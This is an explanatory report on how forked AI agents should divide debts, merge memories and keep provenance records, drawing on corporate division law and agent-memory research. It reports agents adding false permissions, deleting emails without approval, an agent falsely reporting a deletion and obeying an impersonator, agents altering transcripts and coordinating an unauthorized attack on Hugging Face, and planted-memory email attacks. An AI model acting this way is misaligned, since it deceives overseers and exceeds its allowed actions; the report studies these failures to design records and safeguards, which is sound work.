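Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found that two small models also sometimes added permissions or restrictions to their summaries that the record didn't support. False permissions were rare, at 0.1% and 1.3% of summaries, but they sometimes led the next agent to do things it wasn't allowed to do. Adding the correct permissions to the summary only partly overrode a false approval. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues repeated the user's instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without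 approval in 13 of 100 sessions. Copying the register into B's context is therefore useful but not enough, and the payment software should also check the register directly.

### Promises made to P

The fork also affects what other people owe P. Suppose the supplier had promised P a refund of 10 units for a damaged box. UNIDROIT's *Plurality of Obligees* describes three ways for several creditors to hold one claim. With separate claims, A and B could each collect 5. With joint and several claims, either could collect the full 10. With joint claims, they would have to ask together. This prevents one fork from collecting without the other's knowledge, but if either stops working, the other can't collect the refund.

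If the claim is for money, the easiest answer is again that it belongs to the firm. The supplier pays 10 units into the firm's account, whichever fork asked. The firm should still name one fork to handle the claim, because Singh's rules allow a creditor to release a debtor. If both forks can act as creditor, B could waive a refund that A is about to collect.

Promises about P's future dealings are harder. Suppose the supplier offered P 10% off its next order. After the fork, A and B each have a next order, but the supplier meant to give only one discount. Copying P shouldn't create a second discount, for the same reason that it shouldn't create a second budget. The supplier could protect itself by issuing a discount code that works only once.

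In these examples the firm can hold the claim for its agents, but that may not work for a promise meant to benefit the AI system itself. Some AI safety researchers have proposed such deals, for example offering a model compensation if it reveals that its goals conflict with its developer's. If the agent later forks, the developer could owe a payment to one copy, a payment to each copy, or one payment for the copies to share. Under Gurney and Morstatter's successor rule, the developer would pay only the copy that did the work. But if P earned the reward before noon, A and B have the same claim to it. The developer would have to specify in advance how it treats copies, since paying each one in full would let an agent multiply its reward by forking.

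## How the law divides debts when a company splits

Company law already has rules for one legal person becoming two. A company can own property, owe money and face lawsuits in its own name. In many places it can also divide into several companies that each take over part of what it had. Lawmakers have had to decide which successor owes an old debt, and who pays a debt that nobody thought of when the company split.

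To compare the rules, suppose that P, A and B were companies. P divides at noon, and A takes 35 units and B takes 25. P still owes the supplier 30, and the customer whose file P misdirected has a claim that nobody knows about. (In reality the money and the debts are probably the firm's, unless the law one day gives agents companies of their own, as some scholars propose.)

### The European Union

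*Directive (EU) 2017/1132 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) sets minimum rules for EU countries that let public limited companies divide. The company's management drafts terms that assign its assets and liabilities to the successors, and must normally publish those terms at least a month before the shareholders vote. When the division takes effect, everything passes to the successors at the same moment and the old company ceases to exist, much as Zhu and Wang's ledger retires P and activates its forks in one transaction.

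If the terms of the split don't assign an asset, the successor companies share it in proportion to the net assets each receives. If the terms don't assign a debt, the successors are jointly and severally liable for all of it. A country may cap each successor's liability at the net assets it received.

Suppose the terms assign B the 30 units owed to the supplier, but B has only 25. Because its claim predates the published terms and isn't due yet, the supplier can ask a court or other authority for a safeguard, such as a guarantee. It must show that the division puts its payment at risk and that the company hasn't already protected that payment. If B later pays only 25, A must pay the other 5. Countries may cap this liability too, or remove it if a court supervises the division and a large enough majority of creditors agrees.

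### Delaware

Since August 2018, Delaware has let limited liability companies, a common American form of business, divide. The company's owners adopt a plan that allocates its property and debts. Under the Delaware Code's *Division of a limited liability company* (2024), only the successor to which the plan assigns a debt owes it. If the plan gives the promise to B, the supplier can collect 25 from B and nothing from A.

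The law makes an exception for fraudulent transfers, which are roughly arrangements that wrongly put property out of creditors' reach. If a court finds that the plan is one, the division stands, but all the successors become jointly and severally liable. They are also jointly and severally liable for any debt the plan doesn't allocate.

The division statute gives creditors no procedure for objecting beforehand. The company files a public certificate with the successors' names, but Donhauser (2018), in *Delaware Law Amended to Allow Limited Liability Companies to Divide Assets*, notes that the plan itself is private and that the company needn't notify creditors before or after the division. The certificate does name a "division contact". For six years, this contact must answer any creditor's written request to know which successor has its claim, within 30 days and free of charge. A firm that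 forks agents could easily offer something similar, such as a fixed address where the supplier can ask which fork is handling its payment.

### Texas

Texas treats a division as a kind of merger, even if only one company takes part. The state's *Business Organizations Code* requires a plan that allocates the company's property and either allocates each debt or provides for its payment. The merger takes effect when the state accepts the filing. The successor that the plan names for a debt is its main debtor, and the other new companies generally don't owe it.

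However, if the old company survives, it remains liable for what it already owed. Similarly, if P kept running after the fork, the supplier could still claim its 30 units from P, even if the plan had moved the promise to B.

If the plan leaves out a debt, all the successors are jointly and severally liable for it, "pro rata to the total number" of them. That probably means the supplier could claim 30 from either A or B, and each would bear 15 in the end, even though A has more money. But the wording is awkward, and a successor might argue that it owes the supplier only 15.

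Creditors keep any rights they have under other laws, including the right to challenge a fraudulent transfer. But the code also provides that property passes to the successors without "any transfer or assignment having occurred", so a company might argue that there was no transfer to challenge.

| | European Union | Delaware | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who allocates debts | Management, with shareholders' approval | The owners, in a plan | The company, in a plan |
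| Debt that nobody allocated | All successors liable, sometimes up to a cap | All successors liable | All successors liable, "pro rata" |
| Named successor can't pay | The others pay, sometimes up to a cap | The others owe nothing, unless the plan is a fraudulent transfer | Other new companies generally owe nothing, but a surviving original still does |
| What creditors can do | Ask for safeguards | Ask who has the debt; challenge a fraudulent transfer | Use their rights under other laws |

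### The debt nobody knew about

P's misdirected file is a harder case than the promise. At noon the customer doesn't know it has a claim, so it can't ask for a safeguard, and P's managers don't know there is anything to allocate. If the plan covers only a list of known debts, the claim is unallocated, and under all three statutes the customer can pursue both A and B.

A plan can also cover debts that nobody has discovered. Delaware doesn't require the plan to list each debt, as long as there is an objective way to tell which ones it means. P's plan could assign B "all claims about messages sent before noon", which would include the misdirected file. The customer could then claim only from B, even if A had nearly all the money. A general clause could also work under the EU directive, which counts a debt as unallocated only if interpreting the plan's terms doesn't settle which company owes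 it. But under the directive, A would still have to pay what B couldn't, at least up to any cap.

A cap could hurt this customer more than it would hurt the supplier, because the customer's claim might be larger than everything P had. If the claim is unallocated and the country applies the cap, the customer can recover no more than the net assets A and B received at noon, however much they earn later. If P had never divided, the customer could also have recovered from P's later earnings.

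A firm can write its own rule for such cases into the register of promises described earlier. For example, the rule could be that any unlisted claim from before the fork belongs to all the forks together. The firm then doesn't have to guess what P might have done wrong.

### The Texas two-step

A company facing many injury claims can use these rules to divide into one successor that gets the business and another that gets the claims. The successor with the claims then files for bankruptcy. Critics call this the "Texas two-step".

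The best-known example is Johnson & Johnson, which began selling its talc-based baby powder in 1894. Tens of thousands of people have claimed that its talc products gave them cancer, which the company denies. The United States Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) describes three attempts to resolve the claims through bankruptcy:

| Filed | Company holding the claims | Money behind the proposal | Outcome |
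|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | LTL Management | Funding agreement worth up to about $60 billion | Appeals court ordered dismissal in January 2023 |
| April 2023 | LTL Management | About $8.9 billion | Dismissed in July 2023 |
| 2024 | Red River Talc | About $9 billion | Dismissed in March 2025 |

In 2021, the subsidiary responsible for the talc claims divided under Texas law and ceased to exist. One successor took most of its assets and kept selling consumer products. The other, LTL, took the talc liabilities, some assets and the right to draw on the funding agreement. The appeals court held that LTL wasn't in financial distress and so couldn't use bankruptcy. LTL filed for bankruptcy again on the day the first case ended, with a new agreement under which another subsidiary, rather than Johnson & Johnson, would fund the payments.

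The third attempt used another division, in 2024, which created three companies. Red River got the claims about ovarian and other gynecological cancers, Pecos River Talc got the other talc claims, and the third company got everything else. Some claimants had already sued over the 2021 division, arguing that it was a fraudulent transfer. Red River also got the liability from that lawsuit, which the bankruptcy plan would have ended.

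Johnson & Johnson had told claimants that it wouldn't divide the company again or start a third case unless 75% of those voting approved the plan. It went ahead with the division when the count was about 70%, and later reported about 83%. The court found that law firms had cast tens of thousands of votes without hearing from their clients or without proper authority. It also objected that the plan would stop claimants who hadn't consented from suing retailers and others. It refused to approve the plan and dismissed the case.

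An operator could do the same thing with forks. Zhu and Wang's budget rule would let the firm give A all 60 units and B none, because the total is still 60. If the firm then assigned the promise to the supplier to B and shut B down, it would keep the money without paying the debt. The ledger could reject any fork whose budget doesn't cover the promises assigned to it. That wouldn't help with unknown claims. The EU's backstop seems the better model for those.

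### The case for using bankruptcy

Johnson & Johnson's supporters had a serious argument for bankruptcy. A trust could review every claim under the same procedures and start paying much sooner. There were over 90,000 claims and only about ten trials a year, so trying each claim separately would take around 9,000 years. Most claimants had lost so far. By the time of the Red River trial, only one award of damages had survived an appeal, and it was worth about $2 billion. Red River argued that its plan would pay claimants twice what they would ever get through the courts.

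The trust would also have set aside money for people who didn't yet know they were ill. Like P's customer, they couldn't vote or object, so the court appointed Randi Ellis to represent them. Ellis asked the judge to reconsider the dismissal, arguing that it would make it harder for later claimants to recover money, but the judge refused, according to Bloomberg Law's *Future Claims Rep for J&J Loses Bid to Revive Bankruptcy Plan* (2025).

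Bankruptcy is only faster if it succeeds, though. Claimants couldn't pursue their lawsuits while the three cases were pending, and none of the cases produced an approved plan. Some women died during the third case. The court also noted that there was "no real company or jobs to save", although saving them is a common reason for using this kind of bankruptcy.

Johnson & Johnson didn't appeal. In July 2026 it offered $5.5 billion to settle some 76,000 claims outside bankruptcy, provided that at least 95% of claimants take part (CBS News, *Johnson & Johnson offers $5.5 billion to settle talc lawsuits*). A week earlier, a federal judge had ordered claimants to show why their cases shouldn't be dismissed for lack of evidence linking the product to their cancers (Chapman, 2026, *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement to end marathon legal fight*). Claimants who opposed the $9 billion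 plan may therefore end up with less, although that plan also had to cover future claimants.

A firm with forks could follow the trust's example and reserve part of P's budget for claims about what P did before noon. Neither fork could spend that money, and the customer wouldn't need to work out which fork to ask.

### Promises that bind every successor

Delaware's rule works badly for some promises. Suppose P had promised to keep the supplier's prices secret. If a plan could assign that duty to A alone, B would be free to reveal the prices, which are also in its log.

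The law on states that break up has a better rule for this. Under the 1978 Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties, a treaty that covered the whole of the old state generally continues to bind each successor in full, unless the states concerned agree otherwise or continuing the treaty would defeat its purpose. A 1983 convention, which has never entered into force, would divide the old state's debts between the successors in fair proportions.

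The same distinction makes sense for forks. A promise not to do something should bind both A and B, because either could break it, but a promise to pay 30 units should still result in only one payment.

### Where the comparison fails

Companies rarely divide, and file documents with a public office when they do, but an agent might fork many times an hour. If the supplier had a month to object to each fork, P could hardly ever fork. If the supplier instead got a notice every few minutes, it would soon stop reading them. The supplier could reasonably review one set of terms covering all of P's future forks when it first deals with P.

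The default rules transfer to AI agents better than the procedures do, because they apply even if nobody wrote a plan. When software forks an agent automatically, there will probably be no plan in most cases.

But joint liability between forks gives a creditor little protection if they stop running after a few minutes. A company that takes over a debt normally continues to exist and has assets a creditor can pursue. B might have stopped running before the goods arrive, so the supplier needs a claim against something that outlasts the forks, such as the firm or a reserve it has set aside.

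## Merging the memories of forks

Suppose that at five o'clock the firm wants a single purchasing agent again. During the afternoon, A learned that a product was out of stock, B agreed to buy that product, and both formed opinions about suppliers. Zhu and Wang's second protocol provides the separate rule needed for merging budgets, but the firm also has to decide what the merged agent, M, will remember. It can't paste the two logs together, because M would have two records of everything P did before noon.

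A careful merge goes roughly like this:

1. Find the common ancestor, the last state that A and B shared. Here that is P's memory at noon.
2. List what each fork has added, changed or deleted since then.
3. Combine the changes that are compatible.
4. Settle the conflicts, or record them as unsettled.
5. Keep the provenance of every entry: which fork wrote it, when, and from what source.

### Merging text

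Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, carries out the first three steps with a three-way merge, which compares both copies with their common ancestor. Suppose P kept each price in its own file:

| Item | P at noon | A at five | B at five | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Ink | 12 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Tape | 3 | 4 | 2 | Conflict |

A's and B's files alone don't show whether the price of paper went up to 6 or down to 5. The noon figure shows that only A changed it, so Git takes A's price. Both forks changed the price of tape, so Git stops and somebody has to choose.

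Conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs, never stop to ask. *Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types for Neural Network Model Merging*, a paper on combining trained models, gives the three rules that make this possible (*Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types for Neural Network Model Merging* (2026)). Copies must merge to the same result in any order and in any grouping, and merging a copy with itself must change nothing. A set that only grows is a simple example. If P's memory at noon contains one note, n1, and A adds n2 while B adds n3, the merge is the union of the two sets:

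{n1, n2} ∪ {n1, n3} = {n1, n2, n3}.

Neither method checks whether the notes contradict each other. If A writes "the supplier has no paper" in one file and B writes "the supplier will send paper on Friday" in another, Git combines them without reporting a conflict, and a CRDT set would keep both. In *CodeCRDT* (2025), several AI agents wrote code in one shared document, and the software merged every edit automatically. The researchers inspected 60 of the 600 runs and found contradictions in meaning, such as duplicate declarations, at a rate of roughly 5–10%.

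*S-Bus* (2026) argues that CRDTs don't suit statements that exclude each other, because any sensible way to merge them depends on their order. Its system rejects conflicting changes when agents try to save them. That would help A and B only if they shared one memory store all afternoon.

### Counting shared evidence once

Opinions can go wrong in a merge even if the forks agree. Suppose P began the morning thinking a supplier was as likely to be reliable as unreliable, so the odds were 1 to 1. P then found evidence that was four times as likely if the supplier was reliable as if it wasn't. This figure, 4, is the evidence's likelihood ratio, and multiplying the old odds by it gives the new odds, 4 to 1. In the afternoon, A finds independent evidence with a ratio of 2, and B finds independent evidence with a ratio of 3:

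A's odds = 1 × 4 × 2 = 8

B's odds = 1 × 4 × 3 = 12

If the firm multiplies the forks' odds, it gets 96 to 1, but this counts P's evidence twice. Counting it once gives the correct odds of 1 × 4 × 2 × 3, or 24 to 1. The mistake lowers the estimated chance that the supplier is unreliable from 4% to about 1%.

If the firm has a record of P's odds at noon, it can correct the mistake by dividing by them:

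M's odds = (A's odds × B's odds) / P's odds = (8 × 12) / 4 = 24.

This also removes the second copy of P's starting odds, which would change the result if they weren't 1 to 1. Engineers use the same correction when they combine estimates from several sensors. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) warns that without it, a whole network can become overconfident, a problem known as "rumor propagation".

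The amount to divide by changes after each merge. Suppose M replaces A, while B keeps working and finds more evidence with a ratio of 2, which raises B's odds from 12 to 24. M already contains everything B had when B's odds were 12, so the next merge divides by 12 and gives (24 × 24) / 12 = 48. Dividing by P's 4 again would give 144.

An AI agent's memory probably won't contain odds. It is more likely to contain an opinion, such as "this supplier seems reliable", without the evidence behind it. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that reports alone can't show how much evidence they provide together. Suppose two reports agree, and each comes from a source that is right 70% of the time. If one report is a copy of the other, there is a 70% chance that they are right. If they are independent, the chance is about 84.5%. The reports look the same in both cases, so a rule that uses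 only the reports must give the wrong probability in at least one of them.

Bara also had a small language model estimate a fictional company's revenue from the same memo up to 32 times. Treating the estimates as independent gave 95% intervals that contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32. A program that grouped reports by similarity didn't solve the problem. It responded strongly to changes in wording and hardly at all to how many separate memos the reports came from.

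A and B would probably describe P's morning evidence in different words, which may be worse than repeating it exactly. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Google's Gemini Pro accepted 11% of false reports about invented people when it saw each report once, 59% when it saw three identical copies, and all of them when it saw three differently worded versions. A note that the reports came from one source helped some models but not others.

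Telling the merging model to count each source once can cause the opposite error. The model might treat A and B as one source because both descend from P, and then ignore what one fork learned that afternoon. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports from two sources and told them exactly how the reports depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost perfectly without further help. When reports from the same source were independent, an instruction to use only one report per source made both models' answers worse.

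The firm can avoid most of this by storing each piece of evidence with its own identifier instead of only the conclusion. P's evidence then has the same identifier in both forks, so the union of the two sets contains it only once, like note n1 above. Confidence in the result is still too high if the new evidence isn't independent, for example because A and B both phoned the same former customer.

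### Agent memory with branches

Several recent systems apply these methods to agents. The early *Git Context Controller* (2025) gives an agent commands to save its memory, open a branch and merge the branch back. *GitOfThoughts* (Shekar, H S and Krishnan, 2026) stores an agent's reasoning and lessons in a Git repository. In a test, two processes collected lessons on different subjects, and Git merged them without conflicts. The researchers then added five contradictory lessons. Git reported all five as conflicts, but none were detected when the files were pasted together.

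This worked because the repository had one file per topic. When the system named files after their content instead, contradictory lessons went into separate files and merged without triggering a conflict. The test used placeholder lessons, and Shekar and colleagues haven't yet measured whether merged memory makes an agent more accurate.

Their other experiments suggest it may not help much with unfamiliar work. On 500 mathematics problems, no way of storing past problems reliably improved a small model's accuracy. Memory helped only when it contained nearly the same problem. A purchasing agent places many similar orders, so it might benefit more often. It also needs current facts about stock and prices, which these experiments didn't test.

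*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) uses a CRDT but adds a check for contradictions. The system records claims, evidence, retractions and decisions as separate, permanent entries, and merges two branches by taking the union of their entries. If one branch records a project deadline of 25 March and the other records 26 March, the merged memory keeps both claims and lists them as a conflict. An agent that needs a date can pick one for its plan, and the system records the choice as a decision without changing either claim.

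Keeping conflicts visible didn't improve accuracy on 282 benchmark questions about conflicting facts. StateFuse and a system that overwrote old entries both scored 97.5%, since the newest fact was often the right one. It did help in 50 simulated tasks where agents could check some facts before acting. Cautious agents that could see the conflicts succeeded every time after checking, while an agent with overwritten memory succeeded in 60% of tasks and took a wrong action in the rest. A plain list of the competing values worked as well as StateFuse, so the firm may not need anything more elaborate.

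### Discarding, summarizing, or asking

Keeping one fork and discarding the other is much simpler. Wang and Zheng's system does this when the first copy commits. This approach suits forks that have only tried things out in a sandbox. L3M, the runtime by Eisenach and colleagues, can retire the losing fork and keep its history in case somebody needs it. But B has agreed to buy something, so if the firm discards B's memory, the supplier will still deliver and M won't know why.

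B could instead return only a summary, as subagents usually do, but it doesn't know which details will matter to A. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 pairs of conflicting figures in document-review tasks and had worker agents read separate parts of the documents. The workers together read both figures in 68.7% of cases, but their reports to the lead agent included both in only 24.4%. The final reports flagged 13.2% of the conflicts, compared with 16.2% when a single agent read the documents alone. The best result was 24.2%, when the lead could read documents itself and choose when to delegate. M should therefore have access to both forks' full logs, even if it starts from summaries.

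Another option is to have a model settle the conflicts. *LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that marks each memory as proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded, and uses a model only for conflicts that simple rules can't settle. On 75 questions with contradictory sources, the software answered 97% correctly, against 61% for a majority vote among agents. In a separate test on the history of software projects, it scored 0.81 on questions about where information came from, while a model that summarized everything in one pass scored 0.00. But the one-pass summary scored higher overall on records from real projects, 0.61 against 0.51, apparently because the software's fixed categories missed some details.

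Asking a person is safest for a large order, but it can waste a lot of time. When Volkov and colleagues made their system decline to answer whenever a conflict was close, its accuracy on the 282 questions fell from 97.5% to 64.9%, while wrong answers fell only from 2.5% to 2.1%. It would have sent about 93 questions to a person to avoid one mistake. When the conflict is about the price of tape, M can use the newest quote and check it before ordering.

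### Promises

Keeping only the newest entry in a merge works for prices but not for promises, because a new promise doesn't cancel an earlier one. Suppose that at two o'clock fork A promised one supplier all of next month's paper orders, and at three fork B promised the same orders to another supplier. If the merge keeps only B's promise, the merged agent M will break A's promise without realizing that it made one. A vote wouldn't help either, because neither supplier agreed to be bound by it. M inherits both promises, and the firm has to ask one of the suppliers to release it from its promise.

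The merge also has to count promises correctly. P's promise to pay 30 appears in both logs but is one debt. If A and B each promised a courier 10 during the afternoon, the entries may look identical but are two debts. The identifiers in the firm's register of promises distinguish these cases. Zhao and Zhao similarly want commitments to enter an agent's lasting memory under an explicit policy, and don't treat a transcript alone as memory.

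### Secrets

Suppose the firm let B read a customer's unannounced product plans, and A spent the afternoon emailing suppliers. Merging A and B gives M both the plans and a way to leak them, which undoes the firm's separation of permissions.

Summaries make this worse because they tend to keep the fact and lose the rule about its use. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) measured how well such rules survived when one agent passed its work to another, with a score of 1 meaning that every rule survived word for word. The score was about 0.80 when notes could be any length and 0.57 when they were limited to 25 words, though nearly all the facts survived in both cases. Two models leaked the information in 73% and 50% of cases when the rules were vague, but explicit rules kept leaks below 15%.

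The safest choice is to leave the plans out of M's memory and keep them in a separate store that M can't read while emailing suppliers. If M needs the plans, it should inherit B's restrictions along with them, even though A never received those restrictions. The firm also has to consider which model performs the merge, since that model may read everything both forks know.

### Deletion requests

At two o'clock a customer asks A to delete their home address. At three, B, unaware of the request, copies the address into a delivery note. Git would accept both A's deletion from the original file and B's new note, so the address would remain in the note. The observed-remove set, a common CRDT, has the same weakness. Removing an entry removes only the copies the remover has seen, so an entry that another fork adds at the same time survives.

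Volkov and colleagues let an agent retract a claim by its content, which suppresses every matching copy, including copies that arrive later. This gave the right result in all 13 test corrections, while retracting by exact identifier did so in ten. Retracting by content could wrongly suppress the address if the customer later gave it to the firm again for a new order. It might also miss the address in the middle of an email.

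A retraction hides the entry but doesn't delete it. StateFuse keeps its full history, Git keeps old versions, and L3M keeps an agent's log even after deleting its inbox. If the customer has a right to have the address erased, the firm must remove it from the ancestor, both forks and any backups. It also needs a list of deletions that every later merge checks, or merging an old copy of P could restore the address.

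### Planted memories

An attacker can email B that a supplier has a new bank account and ask it to remember this for future payments. If B saves the claim as a fact, merging passes it on to M, although A never read the email. Giving priority to the newest entry favors the attacker, who can always send another message.

Voting also fails if the attacker reached P before noon, because both forks then have the same false account number. A three-way merge wouldn't list it for review, since neither fork has changed it since the common ancestor. The firm therefore needs to check important entries in the ancestor as well as the forks' changes.

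StateFuse can reject entries with invalid signatures, but B would sign the false account number with a valid key. Ranking entries by source is more useful. LatticeMind does this for software projects, where it ranks a code change above a note and uses recency only to break ties. The firm could likewise require a bank account number to come from its verified supplier records, however many emails give a different one.

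L3M lets an agent edit its own copy of the lasting instructions that agents share, but only a person can publish the changes for others. This protects future agents if the reviewer notices the problem, which is easier when each entry lists its source. If the firm later discovers the false email, it can also use the listed sources to find the other conclusions B drew from that email.

### Remembering two afternoons

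Suppose A learned at 2:00 that the product was out of stock, and B agreed to buy it at 2:10. If the firm merges the logs by time, M's memory will look like that of one agent that ordered a product it knew was unavailable. M might then tell the supplier that it ordered carelessly, or conclude that the stock report was wrong.

M's memory should instead record that P forked at noon, that A learned about the shortage, and that B placed the order without knowing about it. It should also record that the forks merged at five o'clock, because M did not know both facts until then. The same applies if A turned down an offer and B accepted it. M has to deal with the consequences of both answers, but no single agent changed its mind. If the supplier asks which answer counts, M can explain the mix-up and ask the firm whether to honor the acceptance or try to negotiate a way out.

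## Recording which fork did what

When the firm discovers at three o'clock that a customer's file went to the wrong address, it will want to know which agent sent it. The file went out at eleven, before A and B were separate agents, and both of their logs contain the message. If asked, each will probably say that it sent the file, and anyone who believes both might start looking for a second message that nobody sent. The agents' answers won't settle the question, so the firm needs a record that its agents don't write.

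### What the record must contain

To answer "which copy did this, and for whom?", the record needs at least these details for each action:

- the instance, meaning one running copy, with an identifier that nobody reuses
- its parent, the time of the fork, and the last entry of the parent's log that it received
- the principal, and preferably the person who gave the instruction
- an identifier for the credential it used, but not the credential itself
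- the version of the model, instructions and tools
- the action, and the result that the receiving service reported

Part of the firm's record might look like this, with the firm as the principal throughout:

| Time | Instance | Parent | Credential | Setup | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | P | None | Token 1 | Version 8 | Email customer file (entry 140) | Mail server accepted it |
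| 12:00 | A | P, up to entry 212 | Token 2 | Version 8 | Start | Running |
| 12:00 | B | P, up to entry 212 | Token 3 | Version 8 | Start | Running |
| 14:10 | B | P, up to entry 212 | Token 3 | Version 8 | Order a product | Supplier confirmed |

The investigator finds one email, which P sent an hour before A and B started. Both remember sending it because each received P's log up to entry 212, and the email is entry 140. If version 8 contains a faulty address book, the firm should use the setup column to find and check every agent that used that version, whether or not the agent descends from P.

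Numbering each instance's actions can also expose copies that nobody registered. If two different entries are both numbered as P's 213th action, somebody has probably started P twice.

The software that passes requests to the mail server and the bank should write the log entries, and the agents shouldn't be able to edit them. Each entry can include a short code computed from the previous entry, so that if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the code in the next one. This helps protect entries from later changes, but doesn't ensure that they were accurate when written.

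### Identifiers that outsiders can check

The supplier can't see the firm's internal record. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance an ID that it could show to the people and services it deals with. The paper compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance history. User accounts aren't specific enough, because one user may run many instances.

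Under this proposal, each instance (roughly one chat session) would have an ID with a unique identifier and "attributes", such as safety test results, earlier incidents, and links to the instances that created it or that it created. Asking the model to regenerate a reply creates a new instance, so even a fork this small would get its own ID.

Chan and colleagues describe three ways to abuse an ID. An attacker could alter it in transit, forge one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different instance. A fork can do the third by accident if it copies its parent's ID. A signature on the ID doesn't prevent this, because the copied signature is still valid. The ID has to be tied to the messages of one particular instance by something the fork doesn't copy.

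*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) says that an agent ID could let a service act against one harmful agent, much as an operating system can restrict a single process. Beyer's draft calls for a record that lets others determine which human authorized the agent, which chain of delegation applied at the time, whether the action was within authorized limits, and how the instance relates to other instances.

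Agent identifiers that work across companies are still mostly proposals. In February 2026 the American standards agency NIST named agent identity as a priority for standardization. Claude Code and Moltis already give each fork a new session identifier, but a supplier wouldn't normally see it. Internal records are often poor too. According to survey figures that AB Support quotes, only 28% of organizations can reliably trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor, and 21% keep a real-time inventory of their active agents.

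### What agents report about themselves

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave when many people can talk to them. They used OpenClaw to set up six agents with email accounts, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. The study shows that certain failures can happen, but it wasn't designed to measure how often.

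While talking to another agent on Discord, an agent named Flux saw earlier messages with its own user ID and took them for the work of a second Flux. It decided that it was either one agent running in two sessions or one of two forks, and it publicly posted its source code to compare itself with its supposed twin. The confusion took about six minutes to resolve. Flux was wrong, but if someone had forked it and both copies had used one Discord account, the messages could have looked the same, so the account name alone couldn't have settled the question.

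Another agent, Ash, falsely reported that it had finished a task. A researcher who wasn't its owner had emailed it a secret and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its local mail program and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner could still see the email on the mail provider's website. If the firm had copied "deleted" from Ash's report, its record would have been wrong, so the firm should take the result from the mail service.

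It can be just as hard to record whom an agent acted for. A researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed the impersonation in the channel where they had already been talking, because the researcher's user ID hadn't changed. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the false name, deleted its memory and configuration files, and gave the researcher administrative access. A record that identified the principal by display name would have wrongly listed the owner. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions, but this works only on platforms that have such an ID.

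### Tracing messages among 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had been communicating on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorized, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, shows how hard it was to establish which agent did what.

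The agents were separate runs, not forks of one running agent, but they were similar enough to cause some of the problems that forks cause. About 95% of the agents in the attack used the same research model, and some had identical tasks. They chose their own names on the board, and METR was at first unsure whether each name belonged to one agent.

METR could trace messages reliably only after it obtained more complete records. At first it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. In a sample of 15 messages about the attack, METR could find the author of only three, and OpenAI later found six. METR then received a much fuller set, about 1,300 transcripts in total, and drew a new sample of 100 messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that had sent them and six to an agent but not a specific action, and it couldn't trace the last one.

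Some gaps arose because a transcript ended too early or a reset erased part of it. After one reset, an agent found messages on the board that it had written but didn't remember sending. A and B have the opposite problem, since both remember sending an email that neither sent as a separate agent.

The transcripts also lacked exact times for individual actions. METR estimated them from the points where an agent had looked up the time, and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. It never learned why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. A firm's record should therefore include when each fork stopped and who or what stopped it.

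A complete transcript can still be wrong. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. These cases were small, obvious tests, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. The record of an action therefore needs to come from outside the environment the agent controls, and comparing it with the receiving service's own record is safer still.

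The agents also had trouble identifying each other. After one accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action, some began signing their messages. At least 19 agents published keys for checking signatures and sent 429 signed messages in total. A signature showed that a message came from whoever held a certain key, but nothing outside the board linked that key to a particular agent. At least one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Real forks might also have shared a signing key.

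METR had over 70,000 messages and files to examine and left much of the searching to AI agents, which made mistakes that METR sometimes didn't notice for a while. If the original system had attached a reliable instance identifier to each message, METR could have simply looked up which instance wrote it.

### Should a fork inherit a good reputation?

Suppose P has paid 200 supplier bills on time, and suppliers now let it pay after delivery. At noon, A and B have the same model, instructions and memory as P, so P's record is good evidence of how they will behave. That record becomes less relevant to B if the firm later changes B's model or instructions.

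But a reputation also gives an agent something to lose. Giving every fork its own full copy multiplies trust, much as copying a budget multiplies money. The firm could then create ten trusted agents, let one cheat a supplier, and delete it while the other nine keep their good records.

AB Support's protocol gives a fork only part of its parent's reputation, 30% in the protocol's example. The inherited part shrinks over time, and the fork spends a probationary period earning its own. This limits the problem, but at that rate ten forks would still start with a combined three times P's reputation, while P would keep all of its own.

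Reputation records can also be false. After the incident with the secret, Ash posted publicly about what it had done. Another agent then put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing a password and deleting it without authorization. In fact, the person who shared the password had asked for the deletion, and the email still existed.

### Getting rid of a bad reputation

An agent with a bad record can return under a new name if it can change names freely. Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, where strangers meet repeatedly and can change their names at any time. Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to accept worse treatment at first. They found that no other arrangement in their model did substantially better, so some distrust of newcomers comes with letting people change names freely.

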